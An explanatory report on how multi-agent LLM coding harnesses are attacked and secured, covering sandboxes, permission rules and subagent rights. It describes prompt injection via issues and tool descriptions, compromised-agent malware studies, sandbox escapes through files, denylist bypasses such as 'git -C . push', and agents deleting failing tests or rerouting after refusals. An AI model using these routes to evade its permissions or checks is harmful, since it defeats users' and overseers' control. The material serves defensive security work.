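# Security controls in multi-agent LLM coding frameworks and their cost in task performance

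## How multi-agent coding frameworks work and where they can be attacked

A multi-agent coding framework is software that coordinates several language-model agents to produce, run or review code. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing test in the date parser", and the framework assigns one agent to plan the change and others to write, test and check it. The agents usually have access to a shell (the text interface for giving commands to a computer), to the project's files, and often to the internet. They need this access to do real programming work, but it also means that an agent acting on the wrong instructions can delete data, leak passwords or run hostile code on the user's machine. Developers add security controls to reduce this risk, but some of those controls also stop the agents from doing what the user asked.

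### The loop of one coding agent

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around it that assembles its context, offers it tools, and authorizes and executes its actions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness's work as a loop of five stages. The harness first assembles a context from the user's instruction, parts of the repository (the project's files and their history), the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model reads this context and plans an action, such as running the tests. The harness then authorizes the action, refuses it or asks a person. If the action is approved, the harness executes it. Finally, the harness adds the result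 to the context, and the loop repeats. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, implements the whole loop in roughly 100 lines of Python, with the shell as its only tool.

Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, write the same process as two operations. With C for the context, g for the goal and t for a tool, an action a produces an output y:

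y = a(C, g, t)

A separate update a′ then folds that output into a new context:

C_new = a′(C, y, g, t)

Most security problems enter through the update. If y contains a web page that a stranger wrote, the stranger's words become part of the context the model uses to choose its next action. The notation does not mark these words as information rather than instructions, and models do not reliably tell the two apart. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which is based on building one desktop harness, derives a design rule from this problem. The rule is that the model's reply is a request, and a permission layer outside the model decides whether to grant it.

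### What changes when several agents share a task

Each agent in a team runs its own loop. A standing instruction ("you are the tester") gives the agent its role, and some agents also have a reduced set of tools. An orchestrator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, decides which agent acts next and what input it gets. The agents exchange messages and usually work on the same files.

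An agent therefore gets information about other agents' work only through messages and the shared workspace. Frameworks differ in how much they pass along. In Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, an agent that starts a subagent (an agent that does part of the task for it) can pass on the full conversation or only the most recent turns, and the harness removes intermediate tool calls and reasoning. OpenHands, an open-source harness, gives each subagent a fresh record and returns a summary to the parent. A summary can keep a hostile web page out of the parent's context, but it can also carry the conclusion that the page produced, restated in the subagent's words and without the page for the parent to inspect. For this reason, Joshi counts text from other agents among the inputs that a harness should treat as untrusted.

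### Three families of framework

Role pipelines imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, agents acting as product manager, architect and engineer turn a short request into a specification, then a design, then code. ChatDev organizes a similar sequence around conversations between roles. MetaGPT appears to be less active now. *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from the software tracker beam, dated the last commit to 21 January 2026 and classed the project as "dying" in May. A catalogue entry for *MetaGPT* also notes slower development this year. Both sources are third-party trackers, and beam describes its own labelling as aggressive. Role pipelines still matter because researchers have tested attacks on them with several agents running, and such experiments are uncommon.

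General toolkits, such as AutoGen and CrewAI, are libraries that a developer imports to build a team of agents. Microsoft (2026) describes the Microsoft Agent Framework as the successor to both AutoGen and its sister project, Semantic Kernel. Developers can use it to connect agents in sequence, run them concurrently, let one hand the task to another, or put them in a group chat. Microsoft released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026 and promised long-term support. When the framework was still in preview, Microsoft promised that AutoGen would keep receiving bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. A later README for Microsoft's *AutoGen* rules out new features and leaves management to the community, so anyone still running AutoGen should probably check who will fix new vulnerabilities.

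The third family consists of harnesses that can start subagents. Developers work inside these harnesses rather than building on them as libraries. Barbaste and colleagues list July 2026 releases of Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex and OpenHands, so all three are clearly still maintained. The March 2026 snapshot of Claude Code's source that they studied has a mode in which a lead agent sends workers through research, synthesis, implementation and verification. The workers get only 16 tools, but these include a shell, file writing and web fetching, so one worker can both read untrusted text and run code.

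The distinction between toolkits and harnesses is becoming less clear. By July 2026 Microsoft was shipping a ready-made harness inside its Agent Framework, and OpenHands can run Claude Code or Codex as a backend. Still, none of the eleven harnesses in *Harness Engineering* imports a general-purpose agent toolkit into its runtime. An attack on AutoGen or MetaGPT is therefore evidence of a kind of weakness, but finding out whether Claude Code or Codex shares it requires testing them separately.

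### One failing test, four agents

Suppose a user asks a team of four agents to repair a failing test. The set-up below is a simplified composite, and real products merge or reorder some of the roles.

| Agent | Text that enters | Code that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request, the bug report, the project's instruction files for agents | File searches; startup scripts from the project, if the harness trusts them |
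| Coder | Source comments, documentation, web pages, tool descriptions and tool results, the plan | Shell commands; installation scripts of any package the coder adds |
| Tester | Test files, configuration, everything the tests print | The test suite, the coder's new code, older project code that the tests load |
| Reviewer | The changed lines, the test log, messages from the coder and tester | Sometimes nothing; in other set-ups, code checkers or a second test run |

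An attack through the tester can succeed without deceiving any model. The harness authorizes one harmless-looking command, "run the tests", and the computer then executes whatever the test files and their dependencies contain. Zhu and colleagues built tasks in which a package's installation hook, or a reporting address in a configuration file, caused a required installation or test step to send data out automatically. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions in what the model reads would not address such an attack, because the harm comes from a program running as its author wrote it.

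The reviewer in the table comes last, but it is a limited safeguard because much of its evidence comes from the agents whose work it judges. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) added a security analysis agent to a team of coder, reviewer and tester. This lowered the rate of successful attacks, but the team remained vulnerable to several types of code injection.

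### Who attacks, and from where

The easiest thing for an outsider to control is some of the text that the agents read. Anyone who can file a bug report, contribute a file or edit a web page that the coder will consult may be able to place instructions there. If those instructions change what the agent does, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which text injected into issue titles caused shell commands to run in a copy of the triage workflow of the coding extension Cline. In a team of agents, an injection may also change which agent or tool the system calls next, which is called control-flow hijacking. For instance, a web page could cause the orchestrator to call an agent with shell access when the task only required reading.

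Attacks can also come through a malicious tool or extension. Many harnesses connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and the model reads each tool's description before using it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the description of a documentation tool contains bait meant to get the model to make an unauthorized administrative call. Extensions can be more dangerous because, as Joshi points out, their files can name programs to run or grant permission to use tools. An attacker who writes one may therefore not need to mislead the model at all.

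In a compromised-agent attack, the attacker controls a member of the team. This could happen when a company assembles a framework from agents that other firms supply. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Code*, simulated this attack with several agents running in each of three frameworks: ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, which recruits roles as a task requires. They paired each of 40 ordinary software requests with 12 malicious behaviours, from recording keystrokes to encrypting the user's files, for a total of 480 cases. To simulate compromised agents, they added the malicious instructions to the agents' profiles and kept the user's request harmless.

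They also tested a malicious user, who puts the same instructions into the request and relies on honest agents to carry them out. The two conditions produced quite different rankings:

| Framework (several agents) | Malware produced, malicious user | Malware produced, compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 71% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 84% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 45% |

Of the three frameworks, MetaGPT was the most resistant to malicious users and the least resistant to compromised agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that it resisted malicious users better because it gives the user's task only to its initial agent, while the other two frameworks broadcast it. They also suggest that AgentVerse resisted compromised agents better because its group discussions keep one bad agent from controlling an entire phase of development. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot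 confirm them because the frameworks differ in many other ways. Compromised coding or testing agents were more dangerous than compromised design agents.

The percentages in the compromised-agent column are for the most effective of seven ways to distribute the bad agents across design, coding and testing. GPT-4o judged whether the software could actually do harm, and it agreed with human raters about 86% of the time. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The newer models tested were not obviously safer. In ChatDev with a malicious user, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 also had high attack success rates, while the small Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest.

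The malicious user also differs from the other attackers in harming whoever later runs the finished program, so restricting the computer the agents work on does little to protect the victim.

Some harm involves no attacker. An agent can delete a failing test to make the suite pass, or run a clean-up command in the wrong folder. The harness can also cause harm. Zhu and colleagues mention an investigation which found that one harness, ZCode, had uploaded snapshots of users' workspaces, including their Git history (the record of past versions). A filter for injected instructions doesn't help in these cases, but restricting which files a process can delete limits deletions whatever their cause. Attack success rates don't count harm without an attacker, so a framework with a low rate could still lose or expose its users' data.

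### Controls, measurements and the basic trade-off

A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit which files, network addresses and privileges a process can use. A sandboxed tester might be able to write to the project folder but not read the user's login keys. Many sandboxes also restrict egress (outgoing network traffic), for example by allowing connections only to one package server.

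A permission rule works earlier, at the authorization stage, and allows, denies or requires confirmation for a class of actions. A team might let agents read files freely but require a person's consent for every deletion. Auto-approve mode skips some or all of these confirmations, so a user could let every shell command run unattended overnight. Both kinds of restriction follow least privilege, the principle that a process should get only the rights its task needs. A reviewer that only reads changed lines does not need internet access. The protection a user gets depends on the settings, and about half of the controls that Zhu and colleagues could confirm across 40 harnesses are opt-in, meaning they stay off until the user turns them on.

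Researchers need two numbers to measure what a control achieves. Task utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes correctly, or the share of checks on those tasks that it passes. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, or the share of checks for attack effects that show the aim was achieved. The test that decides each result is called an oracle. It could be a script that checks whether a protected record is still in the database.

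One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks shows how they calculate utility and attack success. The agent has to write a scheduler that retries failed jobs, and the task includes misleading maintenance notes meant to draw it into unauthorized actions. Nine oracles check the legitimate work and five check for attack effects. If an agent passes eight of the nine utility checks but also purges a queue and uploads a confidential manifest, its utility is 8/9, or 89%, and the attack success rate for that run is 2/5, or 40%. Wang and colleagues instead count a case as a success for the attacker if the finished software can carry out the malicious behaviour, so a 40% rate in one study does not mean the same as 40% in the other.

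Coding agents need the shell and the network to do their work, but attacks use them too, so restricting them to improve security can also reduce utility. Zhu and colleagues tested network isolation on single coding agents running GLM-5.2 in several harnesses. Isolation cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8% but lowered utility by 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 additional failed checks, 161 were for work that required the network, while results on local code barely changed. When the same researchers blocked specific dangerous commands, attack success fell and utility rose slightly, since some of the attacks had also been disrupting the user's task.

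## Sandboxes: what agent-written code can reach

Besides the network isolation that Zhu and colleagues tested, a sandbox limits access to files and privileges. These limits apply while a program runs, so they still hold when an approved command such as "run the tests" starts other programs that the harness never inspected.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses), argues for operating-system limits because attackers often get around a list of approved commands by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. Operating-system limits apply to both tools, however they are started.

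### How a sandbox confines a command

According to Anthropic, when a tester agent runs a project's test suite in Claude Code on Linux with the sandbox turned on, Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap, a program that runs it in a restricted environment. Every program the tests start inherits the same restrictions. On macOS, Claude Code uses the built-in Seatbelt framework instead.

Bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the computer's files, with some folders mounted as writable and others as read-only. By default, the tests can write to the workspace (the project folder) and to a temporary folder. If a test tries to change the user's shell startup file, the operating system returns an error.

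Claude Code's sandbox also keeps some files inside the workspace read-only, including Claude Code's settings, its subagent definitions, its list of MCP servers and the repository's Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. A command that could edit these files could grant itself new permissions or plant a script that later runs outside the sandbox. Codex also makes the repository's Git folder and its own configuration folders read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

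Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read the entire computer except certain denied folders, and Anthropic warns that this includes files with login credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users have to name the files themselves.

The sandbox blocks all network access by default. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, a separate set of network connections whose only route to the outside is a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. When the tests request a package, the proxy checks the server's name against an allowlist of domains. The list starts empty, so in an ordinary interactive session the user gets a prompt the first time a command needs a new domain. After approving a name, the proxy looks up its IP address and refuses the connection if the address leads to the user's own machine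 or to a cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out credentials.

The proxy breaks some legitimate work. Most database drivers and plain SSH (a common way to log in to remote machines) ignore it, so they cannot connect even to an allowed server. Anthropic suggests running the affected command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. Companies also have to decide what goes on the allowlist. OpenAI runs Codex internally with a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

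Privilege limits keep a process from undoing the other restrictions. A sandboxed process should run under an ordinary user account, because a process running as administrator could change system files or network settings. Linux also splits the administrator's powers into separate "capabilities", such as reconfiguring the network, and a container can start without the ones it does not need.

A system-call filter further restricts what agent-written code can do. Programs open files and start processes through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the filter rejects chosen calls. Codex on Linux applies one such filter, seccomp, by default. In Claude Code, the filter is an optional installation that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. One of these sockets controls Docker, the most common container software, and a process that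 can use it has, in effect, access to the whole host.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network isolation a misled agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and that without file isolation it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The bubblewrap and Seatbelt set-ups are process sandboxes. The confined command uses the host's kernel and installed programs, and often its files, so the sandbox starts quickly and the user's compilers and tools are already available.

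Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools, web tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox, so a rule that hides a file from sandboxed commands doesn't stop Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening that file. Likewise, the domain allowlist doesn't limit the web-fetching tool. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox runtime, still a research preview, that puts all of Claude Code inside the same kind of boundary.

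A container has its own file system, built from a stored image, and code inside it can access only the host folders mounted into it. But Docker containers share the host's kernel, as Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* notes. A flaw in that kernel could let code inside the container take over the host.

A framework can also run code in a container while adding few restrictions of its own. AutoGen's container option, in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.docker._docker_code_executor*, starts a standard Python image, mounts the working folder as writable and stops each piece of code after 60 seconds. It doesn't limit network access, choose an unprivileged user or drop any capabilities. Those settings come from the image and Docker's defaults, which normally allow outgoing connections.

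A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only the physical hardware and the hypervisor with other machines. Anthropic describes this as the strongest isolation of the options it compares. MicroVMs, such as Firecracker, are cut-down virtual machines that provide a separate kernel with less overhead. The choice between a container and a virtual machine mostly matters against attackers who can exploit the kernel. Code in either can still damage the project if it is mounted as writable, and can send it elsewhere if the network is open.

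### Defaults in current frameworks

General toolkits leave most of these decisions to the developer. AutoGen's default code runner, described in Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors*, uses Docker if it is available and otherwise runs code directly on the user's machine, with a warning. The same program may therefore run agent-written code in a container on one developer's laptop and outside one on a colleague's. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors.local* labels the fallback with a "Danger" notice.

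CrewAI has removed its code-running tool, according to a notice at the top of its *Code Interpreter* page, and now directs developers to outside sandbox services such as E2B and Modal. The rest of the page still explains how to use the removed tool and recommends Docker, which could mislead a reader who skips the notice.

| Framework | Where agent-written code runs by default | Network by default | How the sandbox goes off |
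|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, from Microsoft | In a Docker container if Docker is available, otherwise directly on the user's machine | The container option sets no limit | The developer picks the local option, or Docker is missing |
| CrewAI | Nowhere: the developer must connect a sandbox service | Depends on the service | No built-in sandbox to switch off |
| Codex on the user's machine, from OpenAI | In a process sandbox that can write to the workspace | Off for commands | The flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` |
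| Codex cloud, from OpenAI | In a container that OpenAI manages | On during setup, off while the agent works | The container stays, but the user can open the network |
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | Directly on the user's machine | Open to any command that runs | Off already; once on, `excludedCommands` exempts chosen commands |

Microsoft ships the sandbox for the Microsoft Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, as a pre-release add-on separate from the core package. The add-on is based on Hyperlight, which needs hardware virtualization on the host, according to *超光CodeAct*, the Chinese edition of Microsoft's guide. The model writes a short Python program, the sandbox runs it, and the program can call the developer's tools from inside the sandbox.

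Microsoft cautions that those tools still run in the host process. A tool that executes any command the program sends it would therefore undo much of the isolation. Microsoft claims that the arrangement can roughly halve response time and cut the text a model processes by more than 60% in tool-heavy work. These savings come from combining many tool calls into one program, so they are little evidence of how isolation affects performance.

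Unlike Claude Code, a similar harness, Codex starts with its sandbox on and network access off by default. Its web search normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to injected text, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even if it is on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it when a required package is missing, unless the user has set it to exit instead. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the model may also retry it outside the sandbox, subject to approval. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the retry needs no approval, and sandboxed commands can reach domains that are not on the allowlist. Users can block both the retries and the access to unlisted domains with stricter settings. For unattended runs in this mode,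 Anthropic recommends putting the whole harness in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

### One sandbox for the team or one for each agent

When agents in a team share a sandbox, anything that one of them needs becomes available to all of them. Separate sandboxes allow least privilege for each role, but the agents still need some way to hand over their work.

In Claude Code, subagents run in the same process as the parent session and use its sandbox configuration. A research subagent that only needs to read documentation therefore runs its shell commands under the same file and network limits as a tester that needs to reach a package server. But background sessions each run in their own process and follow their own settings.

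Agents can share a sandbox configuration without sharing a running environment. On Linux, Claude Code gives each sandboxed command its own localhost, the address programs use to reach servers on their own machine. If a coder agent starts a web server in one command, a tester agent running a separate command should not be able to connect to it. The team can lose a useful way of testing without gaining any separation between the agents' files.

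AutoGen lets developers choose whether agents share a container. By default, each instance of its container option gets a uniquely named container, so a developer can separate agents by giving each its own instance. OpenAI recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes an experimental design in which each agent session runs in its own "cell". Each cell signs its requests with its own cryptographic key, so one agent cannot act under another's identity.

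Separate containers protect less when they mount the same project folder. Suppose the coder can browse the web but has no passwords, while the tester has no internet access but holds the password for a company test database. A misleading documentation page causes the coder to add a harmful helper file to the test folder. When the tester runs the suite, the helper runs in the tester's container and can use the password to read or delete records. It can also copy those records to the project folder, and code in the coder's container can then send them out. The helper can also add a false entry for a passed security check to the test log, which the reviewer may accept.

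Both sandboxes worked as configured in this example. The tester never read the web page and the coder never had the password, but the shared folder connected the two. Making the folder read-only for the reviewer would not help, since reading the log is enough to mislead it. It is safer to run the tests in a fresh container without valuable credentials and to keep the tester's output away from any agent with open internet access. This makes it harder to test against a real database, so a team may have to keep a disposable one for testing.

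Git worktrees, which are separate working copies of one repository, also only partly separate agents. Committing from a worktree writes to the repository's shared Git folder, so Claude Code's sandbox allows writes there, except to hooks and configuration. One agent could presumably move or damage a branch that another agent is using.

A persistent sandbox lets an agent see an error, correct its code and run it again without starting over, but it also preserves whatever a hostile program left behind. E2B advises developers who connect its service to CrewAI to use persistent mode only when state must survive between calls.

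### What a sandbox leaves exposed

Code in a sandbox can use any secret that someone puts there. To limit this risk, OpenAI's Codex cloud provides network access and the secrets needed to install software during a setup phase, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. On their own machines, Codex users can mark files as unreadable.

Claude Code has an option called masking for tasks that need a credential. The user names a token and the servers that may receive it. Sandboxed commands receive only a placeholder, and when a request to one of those servers contains the placeholder, the proxy substitutes the real token. Code in the sandbox never holds the token, so it cannot steal it, but it can still make requests that use the token. If the token allows its owner to delete a repository, a misled agent could send that request through the proxy. Masking also requires an experimental setting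 that lets the proxy decrypt traffic.

Without that setting, the proxy checks the server's name but not what the command sends to it. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can enable data theft, because many people can receive data there. Code may also be able to name an allowed server but connect to a different one. Even with a perfect allowlist, the model provider still receives the user's prompts and the files that the agent reads.

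Files an agent writes inside a sandbox can cause harm outside it, even after the agent has finished, if an editor, a Git tool or another program on the host later opens the workspace and acts on them. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the security firm Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could cross their security boundaries without breaking the sandbox, typically by writing files that trusted programs outside later used. Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws, and OpenAI paid a bounty. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but downgraded them as hard to exploit and reportedly did not patch them.

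Commey traces many such failures to checks that approve a name, such as a file path, which a later step then uses to reach something else. For instance, the path may be a link to a file outside the workspace. In Commey's design, the agent's cell has no direct access to file contents, the network or other programs. It sends each request to a broker, a separate program that works out exactly which file or program the request would affect and then decides whether to allow it. The broker then checks that it is acting on that same file or program.

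Commey ran 74 attacks against several configurations and assumed that the attacker already had full control of an agent:

| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | 66 |
| Tool allowlist and a typical command sandbox | 56 |
| Commey's design | 2 |

Two attacks beat Commey's design, both by hiding a secret in traffic to an allowed address. The design held another 14 attacks for a person to review, so part of its protection depends on that person's judgment. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 workflows, which suggests it would hinder real projects.

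Commey built the attack suite to test the kinds of gap that the new design closes, so the 56 successes do not mean that three quarters of real attacks defeat an ordinary sandbox. The suite does include replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. The prototype runs only on macOS. Seven of the eight flaws that Commey found in it during development were mismatches of the kind it was meant to prevent, so these boundaries are evidently hard to build correctly, even for someone looking for the problem.

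### NVIDIA's recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team treats three controls as mandatory and recommends six more. The team bases these choices on its experience with attacks and does not report how many attacks each control stops.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good locations | Required | Stops code from sending out data or giving an attacker remote access without a further exploit |
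| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Protects files that run automatically or that could help an attacker stay on the machine |
| Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere | Required | Hooks, skills and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Makes it harder to explore the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, under a separate user account where possible | Recommended | Confines hooks, startup scripts and tools that a command sandbox misses |
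| Use virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | Limits the damage from a kernel exploit |
| Ask the user each time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | One approval should not cover later actions that the user has not seen |
| Supply secrets through a separate injection mechanism | Recommended | Keeps the agent from holding them |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | Prevents code, intellectual property and secrets from building up |

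NVIDIA suggests applying these controls in tiers. A company first bans access to critical files outside the workspace, and neither a user's settings nor an approval can override the ban. Agents can then read and write freely inside the workspace, except for configuration files. Specific exceptions cover known needs, such as reading a particular login key. The system denies everything else unless the user approves it case by case.

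Codex's local defaults meet the first two required controls reasonably well, and Claude Code comes close once the user turns on its sandbox. The third is harder for both to meet. NVIDIA wants configuration files to be off limits to the agent even with the user's approval, but Claude Code can offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user agrees.

NVIDIA also lists instruction files such as CLAUDE.md among the files to protect, because an attacker who changes one can influence the agent's behaviour for a long time. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of protected workspace files includes them. Leaving them writable is practical because developers often ask agents to update project instructions. In a team of agents, though, one misled agent's change could reach every agent that later loads the file.

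## Permission rules, approvals and the rights of subagents

Permission rules and approvals determine whether an action runs. According to course slides from UT Austin, a sandbox limits what the agent can touch, while approvals determine when it must ask. Permission rules also apply to Claude Code's file and web tools, which its sandbox doesn't cover.

### The path of one requested action

When a tester agent in Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which starts a JavaScript project's test suite, Claude Code first looks for a matching permission rule. According to Anthropic, it checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, which prompt the user, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. For example, if a user denies every `aws` command, also allowing `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

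If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without asking and prompts the user about most others. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a language model, judges in the user's place whether an action is acceptable. Once an action is approved, Claude Code runs it, inside the sandbox if the user has turned that on.

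Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md can change what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code permits.

Other harnesses resolve conflicting rules differently. Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code of OpenCode, an open-source harness, that it applies the last matching rule, so a specific rule placed after a general one can override it. Developers who copy rules from one harness to another could therefore end up with different protection.

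A user's answer to a permission prompt can also add a rule. For `npm test`, for example, Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option that saves an allow rule for every command beginning with those words. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the repository, including its worktrees, so an answer given to a tester agent can also cover agents in later sessions.

### What the rules can match

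Command rules match the text of a command. In Claude Code, `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that begin with `git log`, while `Bash(git *)` allows every Git command, including some that start other programs. Claude Code splits a compound command into parts and checks each part against the rules. The whole command runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, and it is blocked if any part is denied.

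A denylist of commands is weaker than an allowlist because the same command can be written in many ways. A rule against `git push *` blocks the usual form but not `git -C . push`, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. With an allowlist, a command written in an unfamiliar way normally triggers an approval prompt. Allow rules can still be too broad. Some development tools run whatever command follows their name, so a wildcard rule for such a tool allows nearly any command.

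Codex and OpenCode both have features meant to make such mistakes less likely. A Codex rule can include examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. OpenCode uses a table of about 130 entries to determine what an "always allow" answer covers, so giving that answer for one commit permits later commits but not every Git command.

Path rules control access to files and folders. For example, `Read(./.env)` in a deny list stops Claude Code's file tools from opening `.env`, which often contains passwords. Those tools run outside the sandbox, which has its own file settings, so a team has to set both the deny rule and the sandbox's settings to protect the file. According to the University of Vermont, an administrator can impose a deny rule that users cannot override, but users can widen the sandbox's read access.

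Rules for MCP servers, which supply outside tools, match the names of the server and the tool. For example, `mcp__github__get_*` allows tools on the server named `github` if their names begin with `get_`. Claude Code ignores allow rules with a wildcard in the server's name, which prevents a user from approving every server by accident. A tool's name doesn't guarantee what it does, so a tool called `get_issue` could still change data.

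Project trust determines whether a harness loads settings that come with a repository. Pi, a small open-source harness, loads extensions and skills only from trusted folders. It loads instruction files even from untrusted folders, and its documentation states that project trust is not a sandbox. Pi records trust by folder, so the original decision presumably also covers configuration added in a later update.

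Read-only modes are a quick way to restrict an agent that only needs to investigate or plan. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe all have one. In Gemini CLI, the model can see every tool but can use only the read-only ones, and the user must approve its plan before it leaves the mode.

### A rule set for one repository

The following Claude Code settings would suit a small JavaScript project in which agents may edit source code, run tests and make local commits:

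```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)", "Bash(git push *)", "mcp__github__delete_*"],
    "ask": ["Bash(npm install *)"],
    "allow": ["Edit(./src/**)", "Bash(npm test *)",
              "Bash(git commit *)", "mcp__github__get_*"]
  }
}
```

In Manual mode, without a sandbox, these rules would produce the following results:

| Requested action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | It matches an allow rule |
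| `npm test && git push origin main` | Blocked | The push matches a deny rule |
| `npm install` with a new package | User decides | It matches an ask rule |
| Editing `package.json` | User decides | The file is outside `src` |
| `git -C . push` | User decides | No rule matches this spelling |
| Opening `.env` with the file tool | Blocked | It matches a deny rule |
| `npm test`, where a test opens `.env` | Runs, and the test reads the file | The rules don't cover what the test program does |

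Together, two of the allow rules also let an agent run arbitrary code without the user seeing a prompt, although no rule allows this on its own. The agent can write any code in `src` and then run a test that loads it. Asking before every test run would close this gap but make the agents much slower to use, so a sandbox is the better solution here.

### What a subagent receives

Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support multiple agents, counting Pi, which needs an optional extension to do so. These nine differ considerably in the rights they give a new subagent.

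In the March 2026 snapshot of Claude Code, permission decisions go through three layers: static rules, a language-model classifier and an interactive dialog. Foreground subagents can normally use all three. Background subagents have no dialog, so Claude Code denies any request that would have prompted the user. A likely reason is that prompts from several background agents would either constantly interrupt a user who may be busy with something else or leave the agents waiting. As a result, a tester that needs a new package may be denied it in the background when the same request would have been approved in the foreground.

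When Claude Code cannot resolve a case, it escalates it to the parent coordinator. It also counts denials and, after a set number, goes back to asking the user. Each background agent has its own count, so repeated denials for one agent don't affect how Claude Code treats another.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so a denial does not necessarily end the attempt. This helps if the task can be done without the sensitive access, but not if the user objected to the aim of the action. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked, which checking actions against permission rules cannot catch.

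| Harness | What a new subagent receives | Additional limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | In coordinator mode, 16 permitted tools | In the background, prompts become denials |
| Codex | Its parent's sandbox and command policy | A model called Guardian can review actions that need approval |
| Hermes | Only tools that its parent also has | By default, it cannot use six of the tools |
| OpenCode | Its own rules plus its parent's deny rules | By default, it cannot start more subagents |
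| Mistral Vibe | Fresh settings plus its parent's saved permissions | Only the "explore" profile can serve as a subagent |

Codex keeps a subagent within its parent's limits but doesn't automatically narrow them for a smaller job. Guardian reviews the exact planned action and a shortened record of the conversation. If Guardian times out or returns a malformed answer, Codex blocks the action.

Hermes, from Nous Research, is stricter about delegation. It limits a subagent to its parent's tools and also stops it from contacting the user, writing to memory or scheduling later work. By default, the subagent can't delegate further either, though the configuration can be changed to allow this. Hermes also blocks twelve especially destructive kinds of command, even when the user has turned off approvals. It reads the approval setting only at startup, so an injected instruction can't change it later.

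Subagents with separate conversations can still share permissions. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which every subagent has its own history and task list, but one permission flag controls file editing for the whole session. In that design, giving a coder subagent permission to edit would also give it to the reviewer.

### Intersection, inheritance and the confused deputy

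Least privilege suggests a simple rule for delegation. A subagent should have a right only if its parent has it and its own role needs it. With E for the rights an agent can actually use and R for the rights that belong to a role:

E(subagent) = E(parent) ∩ R(role)

*When Child Inherits* (2026) treats a subagent's role as the upper bound on the resources it can use. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes the intersection of rights across the whole chain of delegation, so a subagent of a subagent can't regain a right that an earlier agent lacked.

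Suppose a lead coder starts a researcher to look up how a date library works:

| Right | Lead coder | Researcher role | Intersection | Full inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run shell commands | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Edit source code | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Post to the issue tracker | No | Yes | No | No |

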